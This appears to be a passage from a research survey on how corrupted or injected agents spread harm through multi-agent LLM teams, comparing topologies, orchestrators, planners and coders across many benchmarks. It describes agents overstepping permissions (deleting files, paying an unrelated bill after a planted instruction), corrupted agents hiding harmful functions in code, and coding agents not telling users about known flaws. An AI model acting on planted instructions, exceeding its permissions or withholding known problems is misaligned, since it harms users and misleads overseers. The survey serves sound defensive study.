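These rates depend on how the researchers identified success. They searched the relevant messages, files and tool calls for keywords, and this method agreed with human judgment in 98% of 100 sampled runs. A language model acting as judge agreed in only 80%. The judge often rejected real successes over a detail, for example when a message asked for payment information and the target action specified credit card details. In the debates, it counted mere attempts at persuasion as successes. The choice of method can change which model has the higher rate. In the software company, the keyword method gives 28% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, while the judge gives 16% and 25%.

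### From the edge of the team to a privileged agent

A software company's CEO can look at the code, but the privileged agent in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, which can change files and run commands, takes input only from other agents. The harmful instruction enters through a separate agent at the edge of the team that reads outside web pages or files. The experiment counts a success only if the privileged agent carries out the instruction. In one team, the browsing agent passed the instruction to a supervisor, which passed it to a planner. The planner concluded that a file had to be deleted and gave the job to the file manager.

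The study covered 180 configurations, with 50 runs each: three frameworks, five topologies, three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1), two everyday tasks and two kinds of goal. One goal was a harmless diversion, such as running an irrelevant diagnostic command. The other was a harmful action, such as deleting files. Averaged over models and goals, the success rates in percent were:

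| Topology | Magentic-One | LangManus | OWL | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 64 | 67 | 62 | 64 |
| Tree | 61 | 63 | 59 | 61 |
| Ring | 57 | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| Chain | 54 | 56 | 52 | 54 |
| Mesh | 51 | 54 | 49 | 51 |

The order is the same in all three frameworks, with centralized teams the most exposed. This is roughly the reverse of the ranking in Huang and colleagues' six-framework experiment, where the top agent of the best-performing team chose between two debaters. The central agent here passes work along instead, and the paper's explanation is that a hub relays an instruction with little loss, while a long chain or a dense mesh gives more agents the chance to rephrase or drop it.

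Distance could explain part of this. In the chain, the instruction had to travel six steps from the entry agent to the privileged one, but in a plain star it would travel only two. The topology labels are again imprecise. The paper describes its star as having several routes between entry and target, which a plain star does not have, and in its mesh the entry agent is linked to only one other agent. The choice of model mattered slightly more than topology. Average rates ranged from 50% for GPT-4o to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

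The attack took control of the entry agent in about 76% of attempts and reached its final goal in 58%. If the two figures describe comparable attempts, the intermediate agents stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that reached them, and in the star only about 15%. The sound CEO in BAD-ACTS seems to have stopped far more. The attacker's skill is probably the main difference. In this study the attacker fitted the instruction to the particular team, and a cruder version that ignored the team's structure achieved harmful actions in at most 8% of runs in almost every setting. The high rates therefore apply to a prepared attacker, and an agent that simply makes mistakes would get much less past the same hub.

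### Teams with and without an orchestrator

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) directly compares teams with and without a central agent. Each team has four specialists and works in education, law, finance, healthcare or news. In one part of the benchmark, a single corrupted agent produces false or disruptive output or misuses its tools. The benchmark tests each combination of model and framework on 50 such cases, and a language-model judge uses tool-call records to help decide whether each attack succeeded.

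| Framework | How agents take turns | Range over ten models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | A central orchestrator assigns each step | 20–60% | 44% |
| Round Robin | Fixed order | 26–66% | 47% |
| Swarm | Each agent picks the next speaker | 28–70% | 47% |

The orchestrator's advantage is less than four points and depends on the model. Magentic-One did better than Round Robin with eight of the ten models, but it beat Swarm with only five, lost to it with four and tied with one. With 50 cases per cell, a difference of a few points for any single model could be chance. Magentic-One teams almost never refused outright. When an attack did not succeed, it was nearly always because the team had tried to carry it out and failed.

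Kavathekar and colleagues also compared two versions of a second framework, CrewAI, one with an orchestrator and one in which the agents worked in sequence. Across six kinds of attack, only half of which involved corrupted agents, the average safety score was 37.1 out of 100 with the orchestrator and 36.0 without it. They warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure, and on their numbers, merely having one gives a team very little protection in return for that risk.

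### Whom the orchestrator believes

All these experiments record whether a corrupted agent got its way, but not why the top agent went along. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies that decision with much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. An orchestrator has four subagents. One pursues a risky goal, for instance by ignoring the danger in a cache-cleaning tool that deletes too much, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorized. The benchmark has 27,826 valid runs on 16 systems, each of which pairs an orchestrator model with a harness (the software that runs the agents and carries their messages).

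Even when another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still adopted it or had it carried out in 72% of cases on average, with rates from 48% to 100% across systems. However, the benchmark includes only 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after being contradicted, less than 3% of the total. A language model made these judgments, and its agreement with experts on a sample of 96 runs was good but imperfect.

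More often, the orchestrator received no evidence against any of the responses. In the largest group of systems, this happened in 73% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 49% even when it had to consult all four.

Labels partly determined which subagents the orchestrator consulted. The harness can show the orchestrator which model each subagent runs on, whether that model is top-tier or cheaper, and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 26% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 75% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which the risky response determined the action rose less, from 18% to 25%.

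Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels. In their paired examples, however, the set of models behind the subagents changes along with the label, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

### What makes a top agent protective

A top agent protects a team when it has independent evidence, has competing answers to compare, and does not habitually trust colleagues because of their titles. The research support for each condition is uneven.

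The best-supported safeguard is independent evidence that arrives in time. Mao and colleagues had the orchestrator consult all four subagents. When contradicting evidence came back, the risk spread in 13% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 57% if it came afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96% of cases. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24% of tasks after a correction from a subagent in the same model family, compared with 3% after a correction from another family. These comparisons are between runs that happened to go differently, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap.

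Ordering a check does less. In an experiment with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, a compulsory check before any file change barely changed the average harm score in all three harnesses (17.6 to 17.3, 16.7 to 17.7 and 20.6 to 21.6, where higher is worse). In the second harness, OpenClaw, a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20% of tasks across all models tested, so it often had little to check against. The CEO in the BAD-ACTS transcript also had little to check against when it sent the code back to the reviewer that had planted the library.

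How much extra answers help depends on whether they disagree with the bad one, as with the redundant producers discussed earlier. Asking all four subagents roughly halved the adoption of unsafe advice, from 64% to 34% of the tasks in which a subagent gave such advice. But the spread of risk fell by only five points, because the extra responses often agreed with the bad one. Evidence in favor of the risky response rose from 39% to 65% of tasks, and evidence against it rose from 16% to 35%. When one subagent recommended a dangerous action, a safer recommendation was available in 84% of tasks and decided the outcome in 25%.

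Orchestrators may do better when a conflict is visible. In another part of their benchmark, Kavathekar and colleagues tested teams in which two corrupted agents with similar jobs contradict each other. These attacks succeeded in 10% of cases with a central orchestrator, 14% in Swarm and 23% in Round Robin, a much larger gap than for a single corrupted agent. The evidence is only suggestive, because success in these cases could also mean that the team failed to finish its task.

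Hiding the labels to reduce automatic trust improved 20 of the 24 scores that Mao and colleagues compared, but final harm fell in only one of the three harnesses. Certifying the labels as genuine raised final harm in all three, though by only 0.2 points in one. A certificate proves which model a subagent runs on, but a subagent running on a respected model can still give bad advice.

Limiting what agents may do seems to work better than adjusting how they regard each other. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* tested a defense that checks what the edge agents report against what they actually saw, estimates how far contamination could have spread, and withdraws risky permissions from agents it no longer trusts. The defense cut the attack success rate from about 48% to 5%, stopping roughly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The paper's blocking rate of 94.8% is higher because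 it also counts attempts that would have failed anyway. The test used one framework and one model, GPT-4o.

Nöther and colleagues instead added a guardian agent that reads every message and ends the run if it detects sabotage. This reduced attack success rates by 27% to 63% in relative terms across the four models tested, with the smallest reduction for GPT-4.1, the most capable. Both defenses shift part of the job of containment from the top agent to a new gatekeeper, which must itself be sound.

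## How much worse is it when the top agent is corrupted?

The hierarchies that lost least in the six-framework experiment all had a sound agent on top. Huang and colleagues also ran a small test of the opposite case. In two frameworks, they corrupted either an agent that directs the work or an agent that does it, then scored the team's programs on the 164 HumanEval problems:

| Framework | Corrupted agent | Its job | Score | Drop |
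|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | User | Gives instructions | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| Camel | Assistant | Writes the code | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| MetaGPT | Product manager | Sets the requirements | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| MetaGPT | Engineer | Writes the code | 26.8 | 23.2 |

Corrupting the directing agent cost 4.0 points more in Camel and 4.8 points more in MetaGPT. That is a difference of only six to eight programs. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the gap between two scores p₁ and p₂ is

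√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 164]

This gives a standard error of 4.9 points for Camel and 4.7 for MetaGPT, so each gap is about one standard error. With the usual 95% margin, a corrupted superior could do anywhere from about 5 points less damage than a corrupted subordinate to 14 points more. Both gaps are in the same direction, which is suggestive, but the size of the effect is unknown. A gap this small would need roughly 800 problems to reach two standard errors. Comparing the runs problem by problem could require fewer, since all four used the same problems.

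The comparison may also mix rewritten instructions (AutoTransform) with altered messages (AutoInject). Huang and colleagues describe it as a test of AutoTransform, but the scores for the Assistant and the Engineer are identical to the ones they report for AutoInject. If those two scores do come from AutoInject, part of each gap could be due to the difference in method.

The study does not class either framework as hierarchical. Its only similar test in a hierarchical framework used AgentVerse on the arithmetic questions and corrupted the solver together with either the planner or the critic, so it did not measure the effect of corrupting a single superior alone.

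Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the role of Camel's Assistant, which has trouble recognizing a bad instruction because its job is to follow instructions. Its prompt forbids it to instruct the User and lets it decline a request only for physical, moral or legal reasons, or because the request is beyond its ability. None of these reasons applies to an instruction to build the wrong function.

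### Corrupted planners

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for teams of two, is a larger test of the same idea. A planner breaks the user's request into steps, and an executor carries them out in a simulated bank, chat workspace, travel service or office. The planner has tools to inspect the environment but not to change it. The executor has all the other tools and is instructed to follow the plan faithfully, in order and without skipping steps.

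The benchmark has 84 ordinary user tasks across four settings. Each setting also has ten harmful actions, such as changing the owner's bank password, and ten privacy leaks. Pairing each task with every attack in its setting gives 840 combinations for harmful actions and 840 for privacy leaks. Dong and colleagues ran each type of attack three times. They placed the harmful request in the standing instructions of either the planner or the executor, and counted an attack as successful if the action took place or the private information leaked.

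With GPT models, harmful actions succeeded in 84.4% of cases when the planner was corrupted and 70.9% when the executor was. With Gemini models, the rate was 85.2% for both. For privacy leaks with Gemini, the rates were 76.8% for the planner and 63.2% for the executor.

In these comparisons, a corrupted planner was therefore at least as dangerous as a corrupted executor, even though it could only do harm through an uncorrupted executor. The rate with GPT models is close to the 83% at which the corrupted CEO in the BAD-ACTS software company got its programmer to take harmful actions, so uncorrupted subordinates seem to give little protection against a corrupted superior's orders.

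Role may not explain the whole gap with GPT models. In a related test, the GPT planner ran on GPT-5-mini and the executor on the smaller GPT-5-nano, while both Gemini agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If this test used the same pairs, the GPT comparison changes both the model and the role, while the Gemini comparison changes only the role. With Gemini, the gap disappears for harmful actions but remains for privacy leaks. The evidence is also weaker than the 840 combinations suggest, because they reuse the same 40 attacks.

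That related test altered messages but not the agents' instructions. Adding material to the planner's input produced harmful actions in 82.0% of cases with GPT models and 88.6% with Gemini. Adding it to the planner's orders to the executor did so in 60.6% and 85.4% of cases, and adding it to the executor's report back to the planner did so in 76.1% and 77.9%. With GPT models, then, a false report to the planner led to harmful actions more often than a false order to the executor. This is probably because the planner reads the report before it writes the next steps, so it can turn the harmful request into its own order, much as the CEO did with its reviewer's recommendation.

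A planner that is weak rather than corrupted also does more damage than a weak executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, teams completed about 30% of the user tasks, even when the executor ran on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor under a Gemini 2.5 Pro planner, they completed about 50%. GPT-5-nano showed the same pattern, with under 60% as planner and about 72% as executor under GPT-5. These gaps are approximate because the partner models differ within each pair. The gaps also depend on the substitute being worse at the job. When Lu and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a different model, the effect was little different from replacing a worker.

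A corrupted planner can damage a team's work by ending it early as well as by misdirecting it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested this in a team of ten agents. An orchestrator receives the task and a planner divides it up. Two researchers, an analyst and a coder do the work, a reviewer and a critic check it, and a summarizer and a validator finish it. In the plan hijacking condition, a false signal enters through the planner and leads the team to treat the task as already complete. The orchestrator is not corrupted, but it accepts what the planner reports.

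Plan hijacking succeeded in 81% to 86% of runs, depending on the model (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5). An attack counted as successful if the team's compliance with the plan fell below 0.5. This does not measure wrong answers, because a team can skip most of its plan and still answer an easy question correctly. After a successful attack, the pipeline restored a correct result less than 10% of the time with each of the three models. The team had a reviewer to check compliance with the plan, but hijacking works by preventing later agents from being called.

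The other three attacks in the study each have their own definition of success:

| Attack | Where it enters | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan hijacking | Planner | Plan compliance below 0.5 | 81–86% |
| Consensus poisoning | Plans and review verdicts | Orchestrator commits without verifying | 79–83% |
| Agent substitution | Up to two of three parallel agents | Later agents accept and forward the content | 76–78% |
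| Injected web content | Retrieved documents | Content passes at least two links unflagged | 61–72% |

Attack success rates don't show which entry point does the most damage. Injected web content had the lowest success rate but reduced accuracy the most, from a baseline of 80% without an attack. Corrupting the planner was therefore not the worst case by accuracy, the measure closest to performance drop. Bappy and colleagues call injected web content the most effective attack, which is true of accuracy but not of the success rates they quote beside the claim.

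The size of the experiment is also unclear. Twenty tasks, three versions of each attack, four attacks and three models make 720 runs, but the paper gives a total of 1,080. Thirty tasks would fit that total and the 90 runs without an attack. Each model's rate for plan hijacking is therefore based on 60 or 90 runs, too few to learn much from five-point differences between models.

Agents also abandon their plans when there is no attacker. Bappy and colleagues examined 147 recorded runs of ordinary agent systems and found abandoned plans in 56 of them. In one of these, after the first search failed, the agent concluded that the compound it was looking for was diamond and skipped the remaining five steps.

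### An orchestrator that controls the result

The orchestrator that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *MADBench* has much more control than a planner, which still depends on others to do the work. It condenses the user's request into a task description for five debaters, who can look things up but cannot change anything. They propose answers, read each other's proposals and revise their own. The orchestrator then reads their final reports, decides on an answer and makes any changes to files, email or bank accounts.

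On 100 factual questions, with all agents running on GPT-4o, a corrupted orchestrator turned every answer that had been correct without an attack into a wrong one. Corrupted debaters did much less:

| Corrupted agents | Correct answers turned wrong |
|---|---|
| One debater | 7.6% or 14.8% |
| Two debaters with a shared wrong answer | 17.0% |
| Three debaters with a shared wrong answer | 28.3% |
| Three debaters, each with its own wrong answer | 11.3% |
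| Orchestrator | 100% |

The percentages imply that the team answered only 53 or 54 of the 100 questions correctly without an attack, so 28.3% is 15 answers. The two figures for a single debater come from two versions of its instructions, one for collusion and one for independent work. A single corrupted agent has nobody to collude with, so the gap between four and eight answers gives an idea of how much wording and chance can affect the result.

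Corrupting three of the five debaters had far less effect than corrupting the orchestrator alone. The corrupted debaters persuaded at most 3.3% of the sound debaters that started with the right answer to switch to a wrong one. Most of the damage came when the orchestrator sided with the corrupted majority, but it often didn't. In one run, all three corrupted debaters ended up naming *Titanic* as the highest-grossing film, but the orchestrator chose *Avatar* because the evidence for it was better.

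The 100% figure is less informative than it looks, because Liu and colleagues instructed the orchestrator to ignore the reports and return a particular wrong answer. The test therefore measures whether GPT-4o follows that instruction when nobody checks the result. They present this direct control partly as a benchmark for judging attacks that have to work through other agents.

They also did not repeat the orchestrator test with other models. They compared models using three colluding debaters, who turned 28.3% of correct answers wrong with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. Because the debaters and the orchestrator ran on the same model in each case, the improvement could mean that newer orchestrators judge evidence better, or that newer models are less willing or able to argue for a falsehood. Better judgment would not restrain a corrupted orchestrator that ignores the reports,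 but reluctance to follow the corrupt instruction might.

Corrupting the debaters leads to harmful actions almost as often as corrupting the orchestrator does. When Liu and colleagues gave three debaters the goal of causing an unauthorized read, one occurred in every task. When the goal was an unauthorized change, the team exceeded its permissions in 96% of tasks, compared with 100% when the orchestrator was corrupted. An uncorrupted orchestrator weighed rival answers fairly well but rarely blocked an action that was not part of the task.

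One banking task shows how this can happen without a corrupted agent. The user wanted only an address update, but a planted instruction in a shared file led the debaters to look at an unrelated bill. At first, two of the five recommended paying it. After one round of debate, all five recommended it, and the orchestrator paid the bill. A single agent that read the same two files updated the address and did nothing else.

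However, these rates include harmless actions that went beyond the task. When a question called only for an answer, the orchestrator sometimes saved its analysis in a new file. The benchmark counts this as an unauthorized change, the same as an unauthorized payment.

### Three powers of a top agent

The damage from a corrupted superior ranges from a few points more than that from a corrupted subordinate to the loss of every correct answer. Much of this range probably reflects what the superior can do. A top agent can have any of three powers: setting the task, choosing among answers, and writing or executing the result. Camel's User and the planner in the two-agent benchmark mainly set tasks, while the orchestrator of the debate has all three powers.

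The earlier example of a judge and two producers can separate them. When both producers were sound, both were right in 64% of tasks and only one was right in 32%. With a sound judge, the team was right in about 93% of tasks.

Now suppose the judge is corrupted but can only choose between the two answers. It is as good as before at telling them apart, so it picks the wrong one in 90% of split cases:

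0.64 + 0.32 × 0.10 = 67%

Both answers are right on 64% of tasks, so a corrupted judge that can only choose between them cannot push the team's accuracy below 64%, even if it picks a wrong answer whenever there is one. This limit doesn't apply to a judge that writes the final answer itself, because it can discard two correct answers and submit a wrong one.

| Corrupted agent | Power | Team accuracy | Drop |
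|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93% | – |
| One producer | Writes one of the two answers | 80% | 13 |
| Judge | Chooses between the answers | 67% | 26 |
| Judge | Writes the answer | As low as 0% | Up to 93 |

For producers of accuracy s and a judge that is right in a share q of split cases, the drop from corrupting a judge that can only choose is

2s(1 − s) × (2q − 1)

The first factor is the share of tasks on which the producers disagree. The second is the difference in accuracy between a judge that picks the right answer as often as it can and one that picks the wrong answer as often as it can. Corrupting a judge that could not tell the answers apart (q = 0.5) would do no extra harm, since it was already guessing.

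Adding producers gives a sound judge more chances to find a right answer, but it also gives a corrupted judge more chances to find a wrong one. A corrupted judge can't lower the team's accuracy below the share of tasks that every producer gets right. If each producer is right 80% of the time and they fail independently, that share is 64% with two producers, 51% with three and 33% with five. In practice it should be higher, because producers that run on the same model tend to fail together. If they always failed together, the share would be 80% and the judge's choice would make no difference.

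The floor also holds only if the producers are sound. With a corrupted judge and one producer that is right only 30% of the time, accuracy falls to 0.24 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 30%.

The power to set the task is different because it can lead sound producers to agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a corrupted orchestrator misstates 40% of tasks, the producers never see the original request, and an honest judge checks their answers against the misstated version. The team can be right only on the other 60% of tasks, so its accuracy is 0.60 × 93% = 56%. Adding producers would not help much, since they would all solve the wrong problem. Showing the producers and the judge the user's original request would help if they compare it with the orchestrator's version and are free to object.

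Liu and colleagues' orchestrator used the task description to make debaters read forbidden files and to give them pointless calculations, which raised typical token use to 1.8 times the normal level. It used its control of the result to give wrong answers and make unauthorized changes. Liu and colleagues did not test an orchestrator that could only choose among the debaters' answers, so the 100% loss does not apply to such a judge.

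A designer can limit a judge to that power by having ordinary software deliver the chosen answer unchanged. Camel's coding setup has a partial version of this rule. When the User declares the task finished, the Assistant must copy out its last program exactly, so the User cannot substitute its own code. The User can still ask for the wrong program or stop the work while the program has a bug.

### Which comparisons are like for like

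A fair estimate of the extra cost would keep the team, its links and its tasks the same and move only the corruption. Leaving aside comparisons of hubs and leaves in stars, the available experiments come close to this in different ways:

| Experiment | Same topology and tasks? | Full hierarchy? | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Camel and MetaGPT | Yes | No | Method of corruption |
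| Dong and colleagues, planner and executor | Yes | One superior and one subordinate | Model, in the GPT teams |
| Bappy and colleagues, ten-agent pipeline | Yes | Yes, but the orchestrator stays sound | Type of attack and definition of success |
| Liu and colleagues, debate with an orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Content of the corrupt instructions |
| Nöther and colleagues, BAD-ACTS | Yes | In three of five teams | Which harmful actions count, since another agent must carry them out |

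Only the last two compare corrupting the top agent with corrupting its subordinates in a full hierarchy. In both, the top agent is usually more dangerous, but not always by much. In the BAD-ACTS newspaper, the corrupted writer was slightly more successful against the editors than the corrupted chief editor was, probably because the writer had the power to write the result even though it wasn't at the top.

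Both experiments measure something different from the six-framework study. BAD-ACTS counts harmful actions, and the debate benchmark counts lost answers, using a single model and an orchestrator instructed to ignore its team. In the six-framework study, the hierarchies lost an average of 5.5 points when a subordinate was corrupted, but there is no comparable figure for a corrupted top agent. Getting one would require corrupting the judge in MAD, or the critic in AgentVerse, and scoring the team on the original four tasks.

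## In a software pipeline, whose corruption matters most: designer, coder, reviewer or tester?

In the most direct comparison of these roles, coding was the most dangerous phase to corrupt in two frameworks, and testing was the most dangerous in a third. That study, *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), corrupted the design, coding and testing phases of three software-writing teams, alone and in every combination. Corrupted designers did the least harm, or close to it, in all three. In a separate study of MetaGPT by Huang and colleagues, a corrupted product manager did slightly more damage than a corrupted engineer. The two studies measured different kinds of damage, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

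### Corrupting one phase at a time

ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company in which design, coding and testing follow one another. AgentVerse's agents instead discuss the work repeatedly. Wang and colleagues ran all three systems on GPT-4o-mini. They paired each of 40 ordinary programs for the teams to write with each of 12 harmful functions for the corrupted agents to hide in them, giving 480 cases. An attack counted as successful if the finished program could carry out the harmful function.

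| Framework | Most dangerous single phase | Least dangerous single phase | Coding and testing together | Success rate of the most effective combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Testing | Design (near zero) | Less effective than testing alone | 71% |
| MetaGPT | Coding | Design | Most effective pair | 84% |
| AgentVerse | Coding | Design and testing, about equal | Most effective pair | 45% |

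Each percentage is for whichever of the seven combinations worked best in that framework, so it is not necessarily the rate for a single role.

In MetaGPT, the design phase includes all three planning agents, while coding and testing have one engineer each. One corrupted coder still got more harmful functions into the program than three corrupted planners did.

ChatDev's testing phase includes a programmer, whom Wang and colleagues treated as a separate agent from the programmer who writes the code. Corrupting the testing phase corrupted this second programmer. Testing may have been the most dangerous phase in ChatDev because that programmer could still change the code near the end. If so, the most dangerous phase in each framework was one with an agent that writes code.

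Wang and colleagues conclude that corruption in coding or testing is much riskier than corruption in design in all three frameworks. For AgentVerse, their results support this only for coding, because corrupting the testers alone had about the same effect as corrupting the designers alone.

Corrupting every agent was never the most effective choice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the conflict between the user's task and the secret one made agents hesitate, and that corrupting more agents increased the hesitation. They offer a related explanation for ChatDev, where corrupting both the coders and the testers worked less well than corrupting the testers alone. The testers' memory includes the output of earlier phases, so harmful code from the coders may have triggered the model's safety training and made the testers reconsider. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test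 either.

GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. Human raters agreed with it on 86% of 407 programs, but those programs came from a different test, in which the user was malicious and the agents were uncorrupted.

The most dangerous phase to corrupt can differ from the best phase to protect. In that other test, where the user was malicious, protective instructions worked best in MetaGPT's design agents, ChatDev's testers and AgentVerse's coders. MetaGPT sends the user's request only to its first agent, so the design phase is a natural place to stop a bad request, even though it was the least dangerous phase to corrupt. Another defense, used when the agents were corrupted, added a warning to the user's request. It cut attack success by 45% in ChatDev and 42% in AgentVerse, but by only 7% in MetaGPT, perhaps because the corrupted engineer there never saw the warning.

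### Planting a fault and breaking the program

The gap between MetaGPT's product manager and its engineer was only about one standard error, so there may be no real conflict to explain. If the gap is real, a likely reason is that an agent planting a particular fault needs control of the code late enough that nobody rewrites it, while asking for the wrong program at the start can be enough to make the program fail.

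The quality scores in *Shadows in the Code* fit this explanation. Under the most effective attacks, the programs were about as complete, runnable and faithful to the user's request as they were without an attack. A study that measured only the performance drop would have found little damage in those runs. But in this paper, a bad specification that produced a useless but harmless program would count as a failed attack. Wang and colleagues do not report quality separately for corrupted designers, so it is unclear whether these agents did no damage or did damage that the success rate doesn't measure.

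A simple calculation shows how the ranking can reverse. A corrupted designer succeeds if the coder builds what it asks for and no later agent removes the fault. A corrupted coder only has to get past the later agents. Let b be the share of bad requests that the coder builds, d the share of the designer's faults that later agents remove, and c the share of the coder's faults that they remove. Then:

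designer's success rate = b × (1 − d)

coder's success rate = 1 − c

Suppose later agents remove 30% of the faults a corrupted coder inserts, so 70% reach the final program. If a corrupted designer instead specifies the wrong calculation, the coder has little reason to object and might build it 90% of the time. A tester that checks the program against the same specification might catch only 10% of these faults, so the designer would succeed in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of cases, compared with the coder's 70%. If the designer asks for an openly harmful function, the coder might build it only 20% of the time. The designer's success rate would then fall to 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%, even though its position in the pipeline is the same.

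BAD-ACTS helps to separate the effect of controlling the code from the effect of acting late in the process. Nöther and colleagues found that when the target was the programmer, a corrupted reviewer or tester succeeded in only about one more harmful action out of 18 than a corrupted designer. Acting later gave the reviewer and tester little or no advantage when they could not write the code themselves.

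A corrupted agent may not need control over the later stages of the pipeline if its instructions look ordinary. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this threat, in which a corrupted agent that writes work tickets leads an uncorrupted coding agent to build a flaw into the software.

Coding agents also readily adopt bad advice. *XYEval* (2026) gave them misleading suggestions on a standard set of software repair tasks. The share of the agents' claims that presented the suggested idea as their own more than doubled compared with runs without the suggestion. The advice came from a user, but a corrupted designer's instructions could have a similar effect. A reviewer would then mistake the bad idea for the coder's own conclusion.

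Bad instructions do the most damage when the whole team works from them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using three Qwen models, six team layouts and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. A factual error in the input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error in a single agent's input. A product manager's specification resembles the shared input if everyone builds and tests from it. The comparison is indirect, because the agents were uncorrupted and were answering questions instead of writing software.

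### The last, first and middle steps of a workflow

Accidental faults follow a similar pattern, doing more damage at the end and beginning of the work than in the middle. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked which steps of a workflow are worth checking when checking them all would take too many resources. They had a language model generate more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and short programming tasks. They then put faults into each step in turn and measured how much the accuracy of the final answer fell, across more than 15,000 runs.

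About 53% of the faults replaced a step's output with a faulty one, 29% changed its instructions and 19% removed some of the context from earlier steps. These proportions came from an earlier study of how often each type of failure occurs in real teams.

Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first step and then those in between. Ro and colleagues explain that later steps can often correct a mistake made in the middle, but no step remains to correct one made at the end. A misunderstanding in the first step is harder to correct because it affects everything that follows.

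The last step ranks highest partly because of the method. If the experimenter replaces the last step's output with a wrong answer, the team's answer is wrong by definition. Comparing the first and middle steps is more informative, because the team can still recover from an error in either.

In MetaGPT, the coder was the most dangerous agent to corrupt, although it works in the middle of the pipeline. This seems not to fit the ranking, but the coder may be the last agent to change the delivered program, because a tester that only reports on it does not alter it. For software teams, it therefore makes more sense to ask who can still change the program than who speaks last.

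Ro and colleagues also found that steps that combine many inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of later steps that used a step's output made little or no difference. This would suggest that in a software team, the agent that merges several coders' work is more vulnerable. The two findings may overlap, since the last step of a workflow often combines several earlier results.

Ro and colleagues used the ranking to order their checks, starting with the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs. For the same budget, this gave more accurate final answers than checking random or evenly spaced steps.

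### How often later agents repair a mistake

A corrupted designer would do little damage of either kind if later agents usually repaired bad plans. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured repairs in a pipeline of three uncorrupted agents. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works out its own answer after seeing the planner's, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions.

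The published repair rates run from 1.3% to 10.0%, depending on the model and role, and the harm rates, for right answers turned wrong, from 0.25% to 1.9%. These low figures understate how often a later agent rescued an earlier one. Barrak describes them as covering all the experiments, but they match the other published results only as shares of every answer to the 263 exam-style questions in AGIEval, including answers that needed no repair. Converted back into cases, they give:

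| Role | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The totals cover 2,104 answers, of which 228 were still wrong at the end, consistent with the pipelines' published average accuracy of 89.2%. Executors and critics each corrected 27% of the wrong answers they received and spoiled about 1% or less of the right ones.

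Even so, most of the planner's errors went uncorrected. At least 198 of the 228 wrong final answers (87%) started as the planner's mistake. Some of these questions were probably too hard for all three agents, so a better planner would not have prevented all the wrong answers.

The repair rate varied widely between models. Assuming each model made the same number of planning mistakes in every arrangement, Claude repaired about half of the wrong plans as executor, Gemini about 14% and GPT-4o about 8%. These are rough estimates, and the models did not face equally hard cases. Claude received many mistakes from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while most of Gemini's cases came from stronger planners and were probably harder to fix. GPT-4o mainly had to correct its own plans, and an agent may well repeat its own mistakes.

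No agent in this pipeline was trying to mislead the others. The planner also proposed complete answers, which are easier to check against the question than a software design whose flaws appear only when the program runs.

Later agents can fail to repair a mistake even when they have the evidence they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent teams, using AI tools to help label the faults. Most faults entered early. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. Agents detected a problem in about a third of the runs but never removed the error. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents repair mistakes.

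An agent's job can also keep it from reporting problems. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), coding agents copied security flaws from the code they were working on. When asked to review their own work, the agents identified the flaw in most cases, but they had seldom warned the user about it in their final messages. Claude Opus 5.5 had warned most often, in 11.8% of the flawed programs, and GPT-6 Astra and two other models never had. An executor told to build from a plan may likewise miss, or fail to mention, a problem that it would report as a reviewer.

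When a later agent intervenes, it can make the code worse. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which agents' code passed its checks but failed to make the program secure. In 52 of them, the repair had introduced a new flaw, and ChatDev and MetaGPT accounted for a higher share of these cases than other frameworks. Like the 95 failed runs, these cases are all failures, so they can't be used to calculate a harm rate. But they suggest that Barrak's harm rates may be too low for software, where a repair can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can.

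### What a reviewer, tester or security analyst adds

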